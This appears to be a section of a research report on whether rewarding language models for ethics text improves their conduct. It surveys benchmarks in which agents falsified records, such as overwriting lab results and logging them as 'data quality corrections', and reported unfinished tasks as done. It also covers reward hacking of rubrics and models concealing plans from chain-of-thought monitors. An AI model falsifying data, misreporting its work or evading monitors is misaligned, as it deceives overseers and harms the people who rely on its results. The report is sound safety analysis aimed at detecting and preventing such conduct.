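Researchers have used several methods to compare what models say they value with what they choose. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), for example, models rated their inclination towards each of a set of basic human values, then chose between an action that agreed with the value and one that did not. Because such studies involve no training, they can show that models' statements and choices differ, but not that rewarding models for what they say caused the difference.

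*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether reasoning first makes a model's advice agree better with the values it says the advice should encourage. Four models rated whether each of ten values, such as security and benevolence, should be encouraged when advising someone in a given situation. The models then wrote the advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. Another model identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. The table shows how well the ratings agreed with the advice in 500 situations, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random labels score about 0.3.

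| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made three models less consistent and one more consistent, all by small amounts. Overall scores were low partly because the measure is demanding. If a model says that both benevolence and tradition matter but its advice mentions only benevolence, the missing value counts as a mismatch, even though good advice often leaves things out. Rakshit and colleagues also found that checking and rewriting the final advice improved consistency more than revising the reasoning behind it.

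The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values by comparing them in pairs, then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value from each pair, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the pairwise comparisons.

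Allowing neutral answers removed comparisons in which the model had no clear preference, but its choices in the dilemmas had not changed. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained to produce a stable ranking. A reported gap between stated and enacted values may therefore reflect how the researchers asked as much as how the model behaves. Adding a model's own ranking to its instructions did not reliably make its choices match that ranking more closely, and often made the match worse.

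*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after alignment training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and follow instructions. The training made answers to personality questionnaires steadier, but those answers predicted little about how the trained models behaved in tests of honesty, bias, risk-taking and willingness to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the expected links between answers and behavior were statistically significant, and just over half of those went in the direction found in people. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in that direction. Telling a model to be agreeable changed its questionnaire answers sharply but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to users.

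Han and colleagues ran the behavioural tests only on models that had already undergone alignment training, so their study can't show whether the training widened the gap. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) has evidence that training may narrow the gap. In its tests, models chose between two actions, first without and then with an explanation of the values behind each. Larger models were usually more likely than smaller ones to make the same choice both times, and alignment training also generally improved consistency.

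### What agents do when a target is at stake

Tests in which models can run programs and edit files come closer to research conduct than questionnaires do. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 simulated jobs with ethical or legal rules and a performance target. In one job, the model had to recruit 50 patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database were eligible. MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and recorded that it had applied "data quality corrections".

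A panel of four models judged whether each agent had intentionally broken the rules to meet its target. The panel found intentional violations in none of Claude Opus 4.7's runs and 62.8% of Grok 4.20's, the lowest and highest rates, and in at least a quarter of runs for most models. The researchers then asked each model to judge its own misconduct. Across all models, they condemned their own behaviour in 247 of 298 cases (83%).

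These models could evidently recognise misconduct, but they often did not act on that knowledge. The gap is slightly less striking than it sounds, because the judging task drew their attention to the ethics of what they had done, while the original task emphasised the target. A model can recognise an error on review that it did not notice while working, so we cannot conclude that the agents knowingly did wrong in 83% of these runs.

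Small changes in context also made a large difference. The agents misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when they prepared experimental data for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when they prepared similar data for a grant renewal. Each figure covers at most 24 runs, but the difference is too large to ignore. Results from an ethics test in one research setting might be a poor guide to behavior in another.

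The same benchmark provides some outside support for Anthropic's training. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 1.3% of runs, and Opus 4.7 in none of its 80. But Anthropic's models differ from the others in many ways, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also had a low rate of 6.3%. Newer models are not always better behaved, since GPT-5.1's successor, GPT-5.5, misbehaved in 21.2% of runs.

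Some agents respond to an ethical problem with text that closely resembles conference boilerplate. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes groups of agents assigned to increase a lending business's profits. Some recognised that a proposal was unethical, but added caveats and language about monitoring compliance instead of rejecting it. The final plans contained both the harmful strategy and the reassuring text. Single agents with the same task switched to ethical alternatives, so the way the work was organised seems to have contributed to the groups' behaviour.

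Web-browsing agents can also use ethical language to justify an unrelated choice. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes a pattern in which agents invoked an assigned value, such as universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature), and then clicked on a discount. Assigned values still affected behaviour overall, and agents with the same value acted more alike than agents with different ones.

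An agent's report can also be false. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues in which 20 AI researchers worked with agents that could send messages and run commands. In several cases, the agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

### Which results concern a reward for stated ethics?

Only two studies, one by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues and one by Singh, rewarded moral text without separately rewarding the right decision. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that style changed but judgement did not improve, while Singh found better choices under pressure. The studies used different models and tests, so their findings don't contradict each other. The results may differ because Singh's grader could compare the reasoning with a visible action, whereas the other grader compared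 only arguments. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same tasks, showing the grader the action in only one run.

Anthropic's results come from training models to imitate good examples. They show that a developer can use ethical reasoning to improve a model's conduct, which would be a reasonable alternative to rewarding an ethics statement. They don't show that the improvement would survive training that rewards such statements. It did survive reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiments, but those tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it, and an ethics rubric that rewards unverified claims would encourage it.

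The comparisons of stated and enacted values bear less directly on this question, because they involve no reward for ethical text. They make it plausible that a model could write a good ethics statement and still falsify patient records. None of these experiments rewarded a model for an ethics statement and then checked what it had done, so they don't show whether such a reward would make falsification more likely, less likely or neither.

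## How far can human authors stand in for trained models?

Until someone runs that experiment, part of the case against rewarding ethics text rests on what human authors did. That evidence is relevant only if premise 3 holds and training on a rubric selects text in much the same way as conferences and journals did. Some differences between human authors and trained models suggest that a model would game an ethics requirement more than people did. Others suggest that a model would game it less, or that the human evidence did not show gaming in the first place.

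### Who has compared people with models?

Several writers have compared reward hacking with human behaviour in general terms. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest account. It uses the term "proxy failure" for cases where rewarding a measure makes it a worse guide to the goal behind it. Its first example comes from Hanoi, where French officials offered a bounty for dead rats in 1902 and then, when the corpses became a nuisance, for tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but soon live rats without tails were running through the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the money.

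John and colleagues argue that the pressure arises when rewards or selection depend on the measure and some ways of raising the measure serve the goal less well than others. Nobody has to intend the result, so the same mechanism can operate in schools, scientific publishing and machine learning. They add that the pressure doesn't guarantee failure, because other forces can counteract it.

Other comparisons are narrower. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likens reward hacking to companies that pursue profit in immoral but legal ways. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting one person to act in another's interests. Its example is an AI agent that runs an online business profitably but by dubious means, because profit is easier to measure than ethical behaviour. According to *Relative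 Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), several technical methods are already based on this economic framework. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) goes beyond analogy and reports that reinforcement learning in regulated settings can lead a model to exploit gaps in the regulations. It cites teaching to the test and banks' avoidance of capital requirements as human counterparts.

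The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers dispute part of this in *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses*, a commentary published with the paper on proxy failure. They argue that the paper's framework doesn't cover intentional misunderstanding. A tenant whose landlord asks for "some weeding" might pull out three weeds and stop, knowing what the landlord meant. An author who understands the purpose of an impact statement but supplies a token paragraph does the same. Training can lead a model to produce the same paragraph without understanding the request, so similar texts may have different causes.

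None of these works compares researchers' ethics statements with a trained model's ethics text. The step from one to the other is this report's own inference, and a general theory of proxies isn't enough to support it.

### A requirement that almost nobody graded

NeurIPS in 2020 barely met the first condition for proxy failure, because almost nothing depended on how good an impact statement was. Hanoi's rat bounty, by contrast, paid residents for every extra tail. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the NeurIPS process in many ways "incentivised minimal engagement". In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, most respondents who had spent less than an hour on their statement still had their papers accepted.

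The 2020 statements therefore show how people do the minimum when a statement only has to be present. They can't show how people game a graded score, because there was no score to raise. A policy trained on a rubric earns more reward for each additional item it satisfies, so it would probably write more than the authors did, and its text might look more specific. A developer who expected short, vague statements like those from NeurIPS could miss a long, detailed one that was false.

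The same difference also allows for a better outcome. NeurIPS never tested whether careful grading would produce careful statements, so the weak statements it received don't show that a stricter requirement would fail. When Stanford's review panel refused to release grants until applicants gave specific answers, some teams committed to changes in their research.

Journal declarations are a closer match to model training, since a missing ethics approval can stop publication. But an editor who checks only for an approval number is applying a pass-or-fail test, so an author who knows one number that passes has no reason to look for a better one.

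### One attempt or many thousands

Most authors wrote one statement in an hour or two and never learned how reviewers had judged it. A training run with 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each would produce 80,000 scored answers, so training can pick up differences that no author could notice.

Suppose one way of describing consent passes the grader 92% of the time and another passes 90%. An author who tried each wording once would learn almost nothing about which works better. The author would need about 1,600 attempts with each for the difference to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance. Training does not run this test, but its updates accumulate small average advantages in much the same way.

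According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores go with genuine quality early in training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, gaming mattered more later in training. An author makes only one attempt, which resembles the start of training, so statements written by people probably understate how far a trained model could game a rubric.

The first year of a requirement is also a poor time to look for imitation. Authors in 2020 had few earlier statements to copy, and the rule ended before they could settle on standard wording. Their stock phrases might have become much more uniform if the rule had lasted ten years.

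People can think of a trick and use it the first time, as the rat breeders presumably did, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the policy already does occasionally. This gives people an advantage in finding loopholes, though a capable language model may narrow it by reasoning about the grader before it writes. But models make many more attempts than authors do, which suggests that overall they would game a rubric more thoroughly than authors gamed a conference.

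### Conscience and reputation

Many researchers would ask participants for consent even if no journal required a declaration. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems and include a number that does some of the work of a conscience. They describe an agent as if it gave each aspect of quality this weight:

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it
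- (1 − λ)w if the evaluation does not

Here *w* is how much the developer values that aspect, *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. An agent with λ near 0 behaves well even on aspects that nobody checks.

Suppose a developer values the ethics text and the conduct equally, with *w* at 1 for both, but the evaluation rewards only the text, with *r* at 1. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

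| λ | Weight on text | Weight on conduct | Share of effort on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |

Wang and Huang prove that an agent of this kind never puts more than the ideal effort into the aspects that nobody measures, and usually puts in less. Their proof assumes a fixed amount of effort, so work on the text takes effort away from everything else. This assumption fits an overworked author better than a model, which can write a consent paragraph in a few seconds. They acknowledge that the effect is weaker when work on one aspect also improves another.

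The larger difference is that training can change λ itself. A conference deadline is unlikely to alter how much a researcher cares about participants. In a model, the updates that make an ethics paragraph more common act on the same network that controls how data is collected, and no part of that network is exempt from training. If careless studies score higher, training makes the policy more careless. Training can also improve conduct, as Anthropic's worked examples of ethical advice did, and no conference has that much influence over its authors.

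Concern for their reputation also restrains human authors, and their peers sometimes hold them to account. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 study of internet censorship that used the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. The networking conference SIGCOMM published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The journal *PNAS* added an expression of concern to a study of "emotional contagion" on social networks after pressure from other researchers. A policy has no reputation to protect, and a low score on one report doesn't affect how the next is scored. Wang and Huang leave reputation out of their model and suggest it as a topic for later work.

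But concern for reputation can also lead researchers to write boilerplate. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers and their employers may fear legal or political trouble if they draw attention to a risk. A trained model has no employer to protect, so it doesn't have this reason to be vague unless its grader also penalises candour.

### What a developer can see

A journal editor usually has only the paper to go on, but a developer can record every command, file and message that a research agent produces. In a simulated study, the developer can also know which participants consented, because it designed them. The developer could therefore compare the ethics statement in each of the 80,000 reports from the imagined training run with the agent's conduct, and base the reward on that conduct.

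This is the strongest reason to expect better results from models than from authors, and it means a developer doesn't have to rely on the analogy. Wang and Huang note that experimenters can control an AI agent's incentives and budget precisely and replicate its behaviour "perfectly". "Perfectly" is an overstatement, because these systems often choose words at random from a set of likely ones, but running the same task a thousand times would serve the same purpose.

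Keeping records is not the same as checking them, however. Wang and Huang argue that an agent's work becomes harder to evaluate as it gains tools, because an evaluator has to check how it uses each tool and how it combines them. If every pair of *T* tools can interact, there are at least

T + T(T − 1)/2

things to check, which is 15 for five tools and 210 for twenty. Few developers would expand their checks that fast. But the formula rests on an assumption about how tools interact, and some ethical duties need only one check however many tools the agent has. Whether it waited for a participant's answer before collecting data is an example.

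Even outside a simulation, a log can show that the agent sent a consent form and received a reply, but not that the participant understood the form or felt free to refuse. Complete records also don't help a developer if the grader reads only the final report.

Developers may have more reason than conferences to fix a failing measure. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to persist where the people who set the measure face little pressure themselves. A conference loses little when its impact statements are empty. A company whose agent invents consent records could lose customers, but only if somebody discovers that the records are false.

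### When an empty statement is harmless

Impact statements are mostly about what other people might do later, so an engineer who writes a vague sentence about misuse may still have treated every participant well and stored every recording safely. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* notes the general difficulty that information about long-term outcomes arrives too late to affect decisions about such work. A journal, for instance, must accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether others can replicate it, and reviewers of an impact statement have even less information.

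An empty impact statement is therefore weak evidence of a gap between what authors say and what they do. The journal declarations and the resubmitted ICLR papers are more relevant, because most of what they cover was under the authors' control. Likewise, if a research agent wrote a bland forecast of how society might use its results, the forecast would be unhelpful, but it would not be evidence that the agent had falsified its data.

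A short, standard sentence may be the right impact statement for much theoretical work, as the 2020 opt-out rates suggested. Counting every such sentence as gaming would exaggerate the problem.

A rubric that gives points only for discussing risks could make a model look worse than it is, or make it worse. An agent that proves a theorem and writes "This study involved no human participants" has said something true and sufficient, but this rubric gives it no points, so training will push it to invent risks. A useful test is to give the agent a study of 80 patients as well as the theorem, because the sentence is a problem only if the agent writes it for both.

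### Other reasons for writing boilerplate

People had reasons unrelated to a reward for writing boilerplate. Prunkl and colleagues list many possible causes, and Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents mentioned several of them.

| Explanation | Evidence from authors | Could it apply to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Some felt unqualified to discuss the impact of their work. | Partly. It may know the principles but lack facts about the study. |
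| Missing guidance | Official guidance was brief, and most respondents wanted examples. | Yes, if it can't see the rubric. |
| Lack of time | One called the statement "one more burden" on overworked researchers. | Only through limits on length or computing. |
| Disagreement | 56% rejected "broader impact" as the right framing, and some saw a "bureaucratic constraint". | Not in the same sense, though earlier training may pull the other way. |

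Ignorance is probably a weaker explanation for vague ethics text from large models than from computer scientists, since agents that broke rules could usually recognise the misconduct afterwards. Missing guidance is a more plausible explanation. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed an untrained model the criteria for medical questions, its marks tripled. If a model's ethics text becomes specific as soon as a developer explains what it should cover, the vagueness came from poor instructions and is easy to fix.

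Lack of time and disagreement with the requirement explain much less when the writer is a model. However, a strict word limit or an instruction to be brief could force a model to choose between describing consent and describing results. Leaving something out for either reason wouldn't be gaming.

Models have probably also learned from papers that already contain standard ethics passages, a source of boilerplate that human authors in 2020 mostly lacked. To find out what the reward adds, a developer would need to measure how often the model wrote such passages before it was trained on that reward.

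Each of these explanations makes human boilerplate weaker evidence about a rubric. If most authors wrote boilerplate because they didn't know how to predict social effects, a model that can predict them has no need to do the same. Only the boilerplate that authors wrote because readers accepted it supports premise 3, and nobody has measured what share of the total that is.

### What the comparison can predict

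The human record does suggest a hypothesis that developers can test. If a grader rewards ethics text and cannot check conduct, training will make the text pass more often without improving the conduct. The record also suggests three signs to look for. The agent may use the same consent sentence for studies that obtained consent in different ways, like the approval number that Marseille researchers reused. It may name more and more risks while the number of safeguards in its files stays the same. It may also make a promise when a grader objects, then drop it from the next version.

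The human percentages can't be used as estimates for models. Authors changed the research in 17% of the resubmitted ICLR papers, but that figure depends on what reviewers had asked for, how much work the change would have taken and whether anyone would check. Models are at least as sensitive to their circumstances. In the experiment with planted preferences, for example, reward hacking began sooner when the bonus was larger. To find out how often an agent's consent statements are false, a developer will have to compare them with the agent's own records.

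## Which criteria are hard to satisfy with words alone?

A model can't satisfy a criterion with words alone if the grader checks its claims against something the model didn't write, such as a consent register kept by another program. Most proposed fixes for rubrics change only how the text is graded. They can lower the reward for boilerplate, but they can't distinguish a true statement about consent from a false one with the same wording.

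### One duty, three criteria

The NeurIPS code tells researchers who build a dataset from real people's data to ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. Suppose a research agent has 1,000 voice recordings, and a separate program has registered consent from 850 of the speakers. A developer could turn the duty into any of these rubric items:

- The report discusses consent.
- The report states how the agent obtained consent for this dataset.
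- The log shows that the agent excluded recordings without consent.

An agent might write boilerplate, such as "We take informed consent seriously and followed all applicable guidelines." Or it might write, "We asked every speaker for consent on a tablet and excluded the 150 who did not give it." The second statement is false if the agent used all 1,000 recordings instead of only the 850 from speakers who consented. The table shows scores for these reports and two others that a developer might see.

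| Report | Recordings used | Discusses consent | States how the agent obtained it | Log shows exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 1,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Specific and false | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specific and true | 850 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific, admits using all 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| No mention of consent | 850 | No | No | Yes |

An item that asks only for a discussion of consent fails just the agents that omit one, and the only agent in the table that did so behaved well. An item that asks how the agent obtained consent fails boilerplate answers but gives full credit to the agent that lied. The log item fails every agent that used the extra recordings, whatever it wrote. It doesn't test honesty, though, because it fails both the agent that lied and the one that admitted what it had done.

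The log item also depends on who writes the log. The agent that overwrote patients' laboratory results in Li and colleagues' benchmark recorded its changes as "data quality corrections", so a grader that relied on the agent's notes would have been judging another statement rather than what the agent did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts tamper-proof, for instance in storage that nobody can overwrite. OpenAI proposed this for investigating incidents, but a reward based on conduct needs the same protection. The consent register needs it too, because an agent that can edit the register could add 150 names instead of leaving out 150 recordings.

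When both records are secure, a program can compare the identifiers of the recordings the agent used with those in the register, so no language model has to judge anything.

### How much weight does a log check need?

In the earlier invented example, studies with careless data collection answered the research question 80% of the time, and careful studies 60%. The question was worth 5 points, so careful studies averaged one point less on it. If the rubric also has a log item worth *w* points, which only careful studies earn, then once every report contains the ethics paragraph, careful studies average 8 + *w* points and careless ones 9. The program divides both by the same total, so training favours careful collection if *w* is greater than 1.

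With a weight of 2, care raises a report's advantage by 0.44 instead of lowering it by 0.44. The log item will stop separating reports once they all pass it, just as the ethics paragraph stopped affecting training once every report had one, but all the reports can pass the log item only if every study is careful.

A weaker check needs more weight. Suppose that a language model reads the log and wrongly credits careless studies with probability *f*. Careless studies then earn an average of *fw* points from the item, so care is worth *w*(1 − *f*) points, and training favours it only if

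w > 1/(1 − f).

| Careless studies wrongly credited (*f*) | Weight must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

When *f* is 0.8, the log item has to count for more than the research question. If the grader also fails careful studies with probability *e*, the weight must exceed 1/(1 − *f* − *e*). Failing one careful study in ten would raise the required weight from 2 to 2.5 when *f* is 0.5, and from 5 to 10 when *f* is 0.8. No weight is enough if *f* and *e* add up to 1 or more, because careless studies then earn at least as much from the item as careful ones.

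The limited evidence suggests that wrongly giving credit is a bigger danger than wrongly denying it. In *Rubric Dropout*, judged against a stronger model, the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly passed about 40% of all the medical criteria late in training. It wrongly failed no more than 3.1%. Those criteria concerned the content of answers, so the figures can't be used for *f* and *e* in a check of consent logs.

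The value of *f* may also rise during training, because training reinforces whatever persuades the grader. A weight of 3 is safe while the grader wrongly credits fewer than two thirds of careless studies, but it may stop working partway through a run if the agent learns to fill its log with reassuring entries.

The developer could instead make the log check a condition for any reward, much as a missing ethics approval is supposed to stop publication. In the example, careful studies would still average 0.80, while careless ones would average 0.90 multiplied by *f*. Careful studies would then earn more on average for any *f* below about 0.89, and the developer would not have to choose a weight. The drawback is that a careful study that wrongly fails the check earns nothing, even if its science is good.

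### Stronger graders

A stronger grader helps when the evidence is in the text it reads. It would be less likely to accept "we followed all applicable guidelines" as an account of how the agent obtained consent. But the true and false reports in the example are identical, so no grader can tell them apart by reading them, though even a very simple program could do so by checking the register.

Stronger graders also cost more. The stronger model in *Rubric Dropout*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training grader, and the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks. A developer who paid for a strong grader throughout training would still need better criteria, since answers got worse even with a strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training.

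### Leaving out criteria at random

Another repair, rubric dropout, needs no extra calls to the grader. At each training step, a program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and scores all the answers to the same prompt on those that remain. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore doesn't earn points every time.

*Rubric Dropout* tests rubric dropout on small Qwen3 models with medical and science questions. Without dropout, the stronger grader's score for the largest model on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, similar to conference boilerplate.

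Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger grader late in training by about two points in medicine and seven in science. This slowed the decline in scores but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

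Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so the method is less impressive than its late scores suggest. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have produced a model scoring 67.5%, while the dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training. But finding that point requires the expensive grader, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

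Ethics text poses a further difficulty because one paragraph satisfies several items. If a long rubric has three ethics items and the program drops half of all criteria independently, it removes all three together only about one time in eight. The paper proposes block dropout, which removes similar criteria as a group and did better than independent dropout at every model size. It would remove the three items together about half the time. But the paragraph loses no points at the steps where its items are missing, so it still raises the average score. Dropout may slow the spread of the paragraph, but it gives the agent no reason to ask anybody for consent. A developer should probably exempt the log item from dropout, because careless studies would score higher at every step that left it out.

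In the same experiments, raising weights did not always help. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, scored 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. The paper suggests that POW3R concentrates pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game. A heavy weight on a log item is fairly safe if a program checks it. But if *f* is 0.8 and the developer responds with a weight of 6, fooling the grader earns the largest reward in the rubric.

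### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find a rubric's weaknesses before a policy exploits them. In their system, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but ends early if several pass without an accepted revision.

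In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the system adds a criterion about the continent.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers, one better than the other. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time on average across nine sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the researchers kept the cycle but stopped asking for answers designed to exploit the rubric, accuracy fell to 72.8%, so those answers do seem to improve the rubrics. They report that policies trained on these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

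Applied to consent, this process would probably turn the item about discussing consent into the item about how the agent obtained it. The attacker would submit boilerplate, the judge would call it uninformative, and the repair would require details of this dataset. But the judge couldn't verify those details. A model can use its training to check that Paris isn't in Asia, but not whether 150 particular speakers agreed to anything. The judge could confirm that consent was missing only if the developer supplied the register along with the question. Without the register, RubricArmor might even train the agent to tell more detailed lies, since each repair requires more details.

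### Penalties for claims the record contradicts

The log item alone doesn't let a grader distinguish an agent that lies from one that admits what it did. To do that, the grader can also check the report against the register and deduct points for each statement that the register contradicts. This would penalize the agent that claimed to have excluded 150 speakers, but not the one that admitted using them.

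The closest evidence comes from Qin and colleagues. Each of their impossible questions came with a certificate listing the claims that the evidence permitted and prohibited. On the 45 harder questions, their attacking model exploited between 36% and 98% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. It never exploited rubrics that followed the certificates. Asking the models to guard against unsupported claims when writing rubrics did not make their rubrics as resistant as those that followed the certificates.

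Zero failures out of 45 is not conclusive, because a true failure rate of about 6% could produce that result. The system that decided whether an answer was unsupported also used the same certificates as the rubrics, so an error in a certificate would go unnoticed in both. Still, the result supports the claim that a rubric is much harder to exploit when it contains the facts that an answer has to respect.

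One of the certificates, on whether vitamin D reduces mortality, at first penalised a confident yes but accepted a confident no as honest, although the evidence was insufficient for either. A consent check could have the same gap. If it penalises only false claims that people consented, an agent can write that the study did not need their consent, as the Marseille institute's defenders argued about many of its papers. The register can't show whether that claim is true, so the developer would have to decide in advance which datasets need consent.

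An agent can also avoid a penalty for false statements by being vague. Nothing in a register contradicts "we take informed consent seriously", so the penalty alone would push the agent back to boilerplate. Combining the penalty with the item that requires the agent to say how it obtained consent prevents this, because the register could contradict the answer. A careless agent's best choice would then be to admit what it did. Its conduct would be no better, but a reader would at least know not to rely on the study. The developer still needs the log item to change the conduct.

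### Giving ethics text no reward

The simplest fix is to delete the ethics items. In the invented example, this would not make conduct worse, because the pressure against care would be the same as it was once every report contained the ethics paragraph.

Deleting them would give up a benefit if rewarding text about ethics improves conduct. Singh's largest model made steadier choices under pressure after it was rewarded for its moral reasoning. Readers also need to know whether participants consented. The developer could have a program fill in that part of the report from the register, or could ask the agent to write it and leave it out of the score. The passage might then be dull and nearly the same in every report, but that would do no harm as long as it was true.

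No study in the literature described here appears to have trained the same research agent with and without ethics items and compared how it behaved. Until one does, the case for deleting those items depends on the arithmetic and on the assumption that the ethics paragraph doesn't affect what the agent does.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. An agent that plans to misreport consent may write the plan there, where a monitoring program can find it. If the reward also depends on that reasoning, training may teach the agent to leave the plan out but still misreport consent.

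OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines on this and related risks. One guideline, according to The Indian Express, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders accidentally saw this reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood assessed the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

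This practice doesn't directly address a false ethics statement, because the grader still reads the statement in the report. It protects a separate source of evidence about whether the statement is true. It also rules out rewards like Singh's, which scored the reasoning. A developer therefore has to choose between rewards that might improve conduct and a better chance of noticing misconduct, and no study has compared the two.

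A model's reasoning may become less informative even if graders never see it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Stronger base models and some design changes also let models do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models grow more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures this during training and again before deployment.

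A log of actions has less of this weakness, because an agent can leave a thought unwritten but can't use a recording without opening the file. Including conduct in the reward is therefore much less likely to make the evidence unreliable, provided that the agent can't access the log.

### What conferences could carry over

Human institutions have tried or proposed similar repairs, most of which change either the timing of checks or what depends on the answer. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a rejected paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, its category, and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the matter, and the ordinary reviewers would not learn of the previous verdict.

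This disclosure would preserve some of the leverage that reviewers lose when a conference rejects a paper, but it is itself a statement by the author. A conference could check it against ICLR's public reviews, but not against reviews of rejected NeurIPS or ICML papers if the authors kept those reviews private. Authors would also have to keep disclosing mistaken flags, of which there were many, so the right to dispute a flag is essential. The equivalent for a research agent is easier to enforce, because a developer can store each objection and check whether the safeguard the agent promised is still in its files several versions later.

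Nishi and colleagues also suggest a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments. Neither proposal has been tested yet. Earlier review could remove authors' best excuse for revising only the text, that the experiments are already finished. It could also produce plans that nobody follows, unless a later reviewer compares the plan with the paper.

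### Making money wait

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review reviewed projects early and withheld research grants until a panel was satisfied. Its requirements resemble the three consent items, since it asked researchers to describe risks and then specific design decisions, followed by yearly checks.

The panel worked alongside the usual committee for research on human subjects. Under US federal rules, such committees should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge from a study. Bernstein and colleagues designed their panel to consider those effects. Some applicants misunderstood this and wrote about risks to participants in laboratory tests, such as a robot injuring somebody.

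Stanford's applicants submitted ethics statements with their proposals, but the panel reviewed the statements only after the programme had judged scientific merit and chosen the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two panellists reviewed each proposal, rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. A serious risk could then lead to a conversation about the design. This order probably encourages candour. Prunkl and colleagues point out that the US National Science Foundation makes "broader impacts" one of its two criteria of merit, and that funders tend to describe impact in terms of public benefit. When impact is judged as part of merit, an applicant who admits to a harm may lose to one who doesn't.

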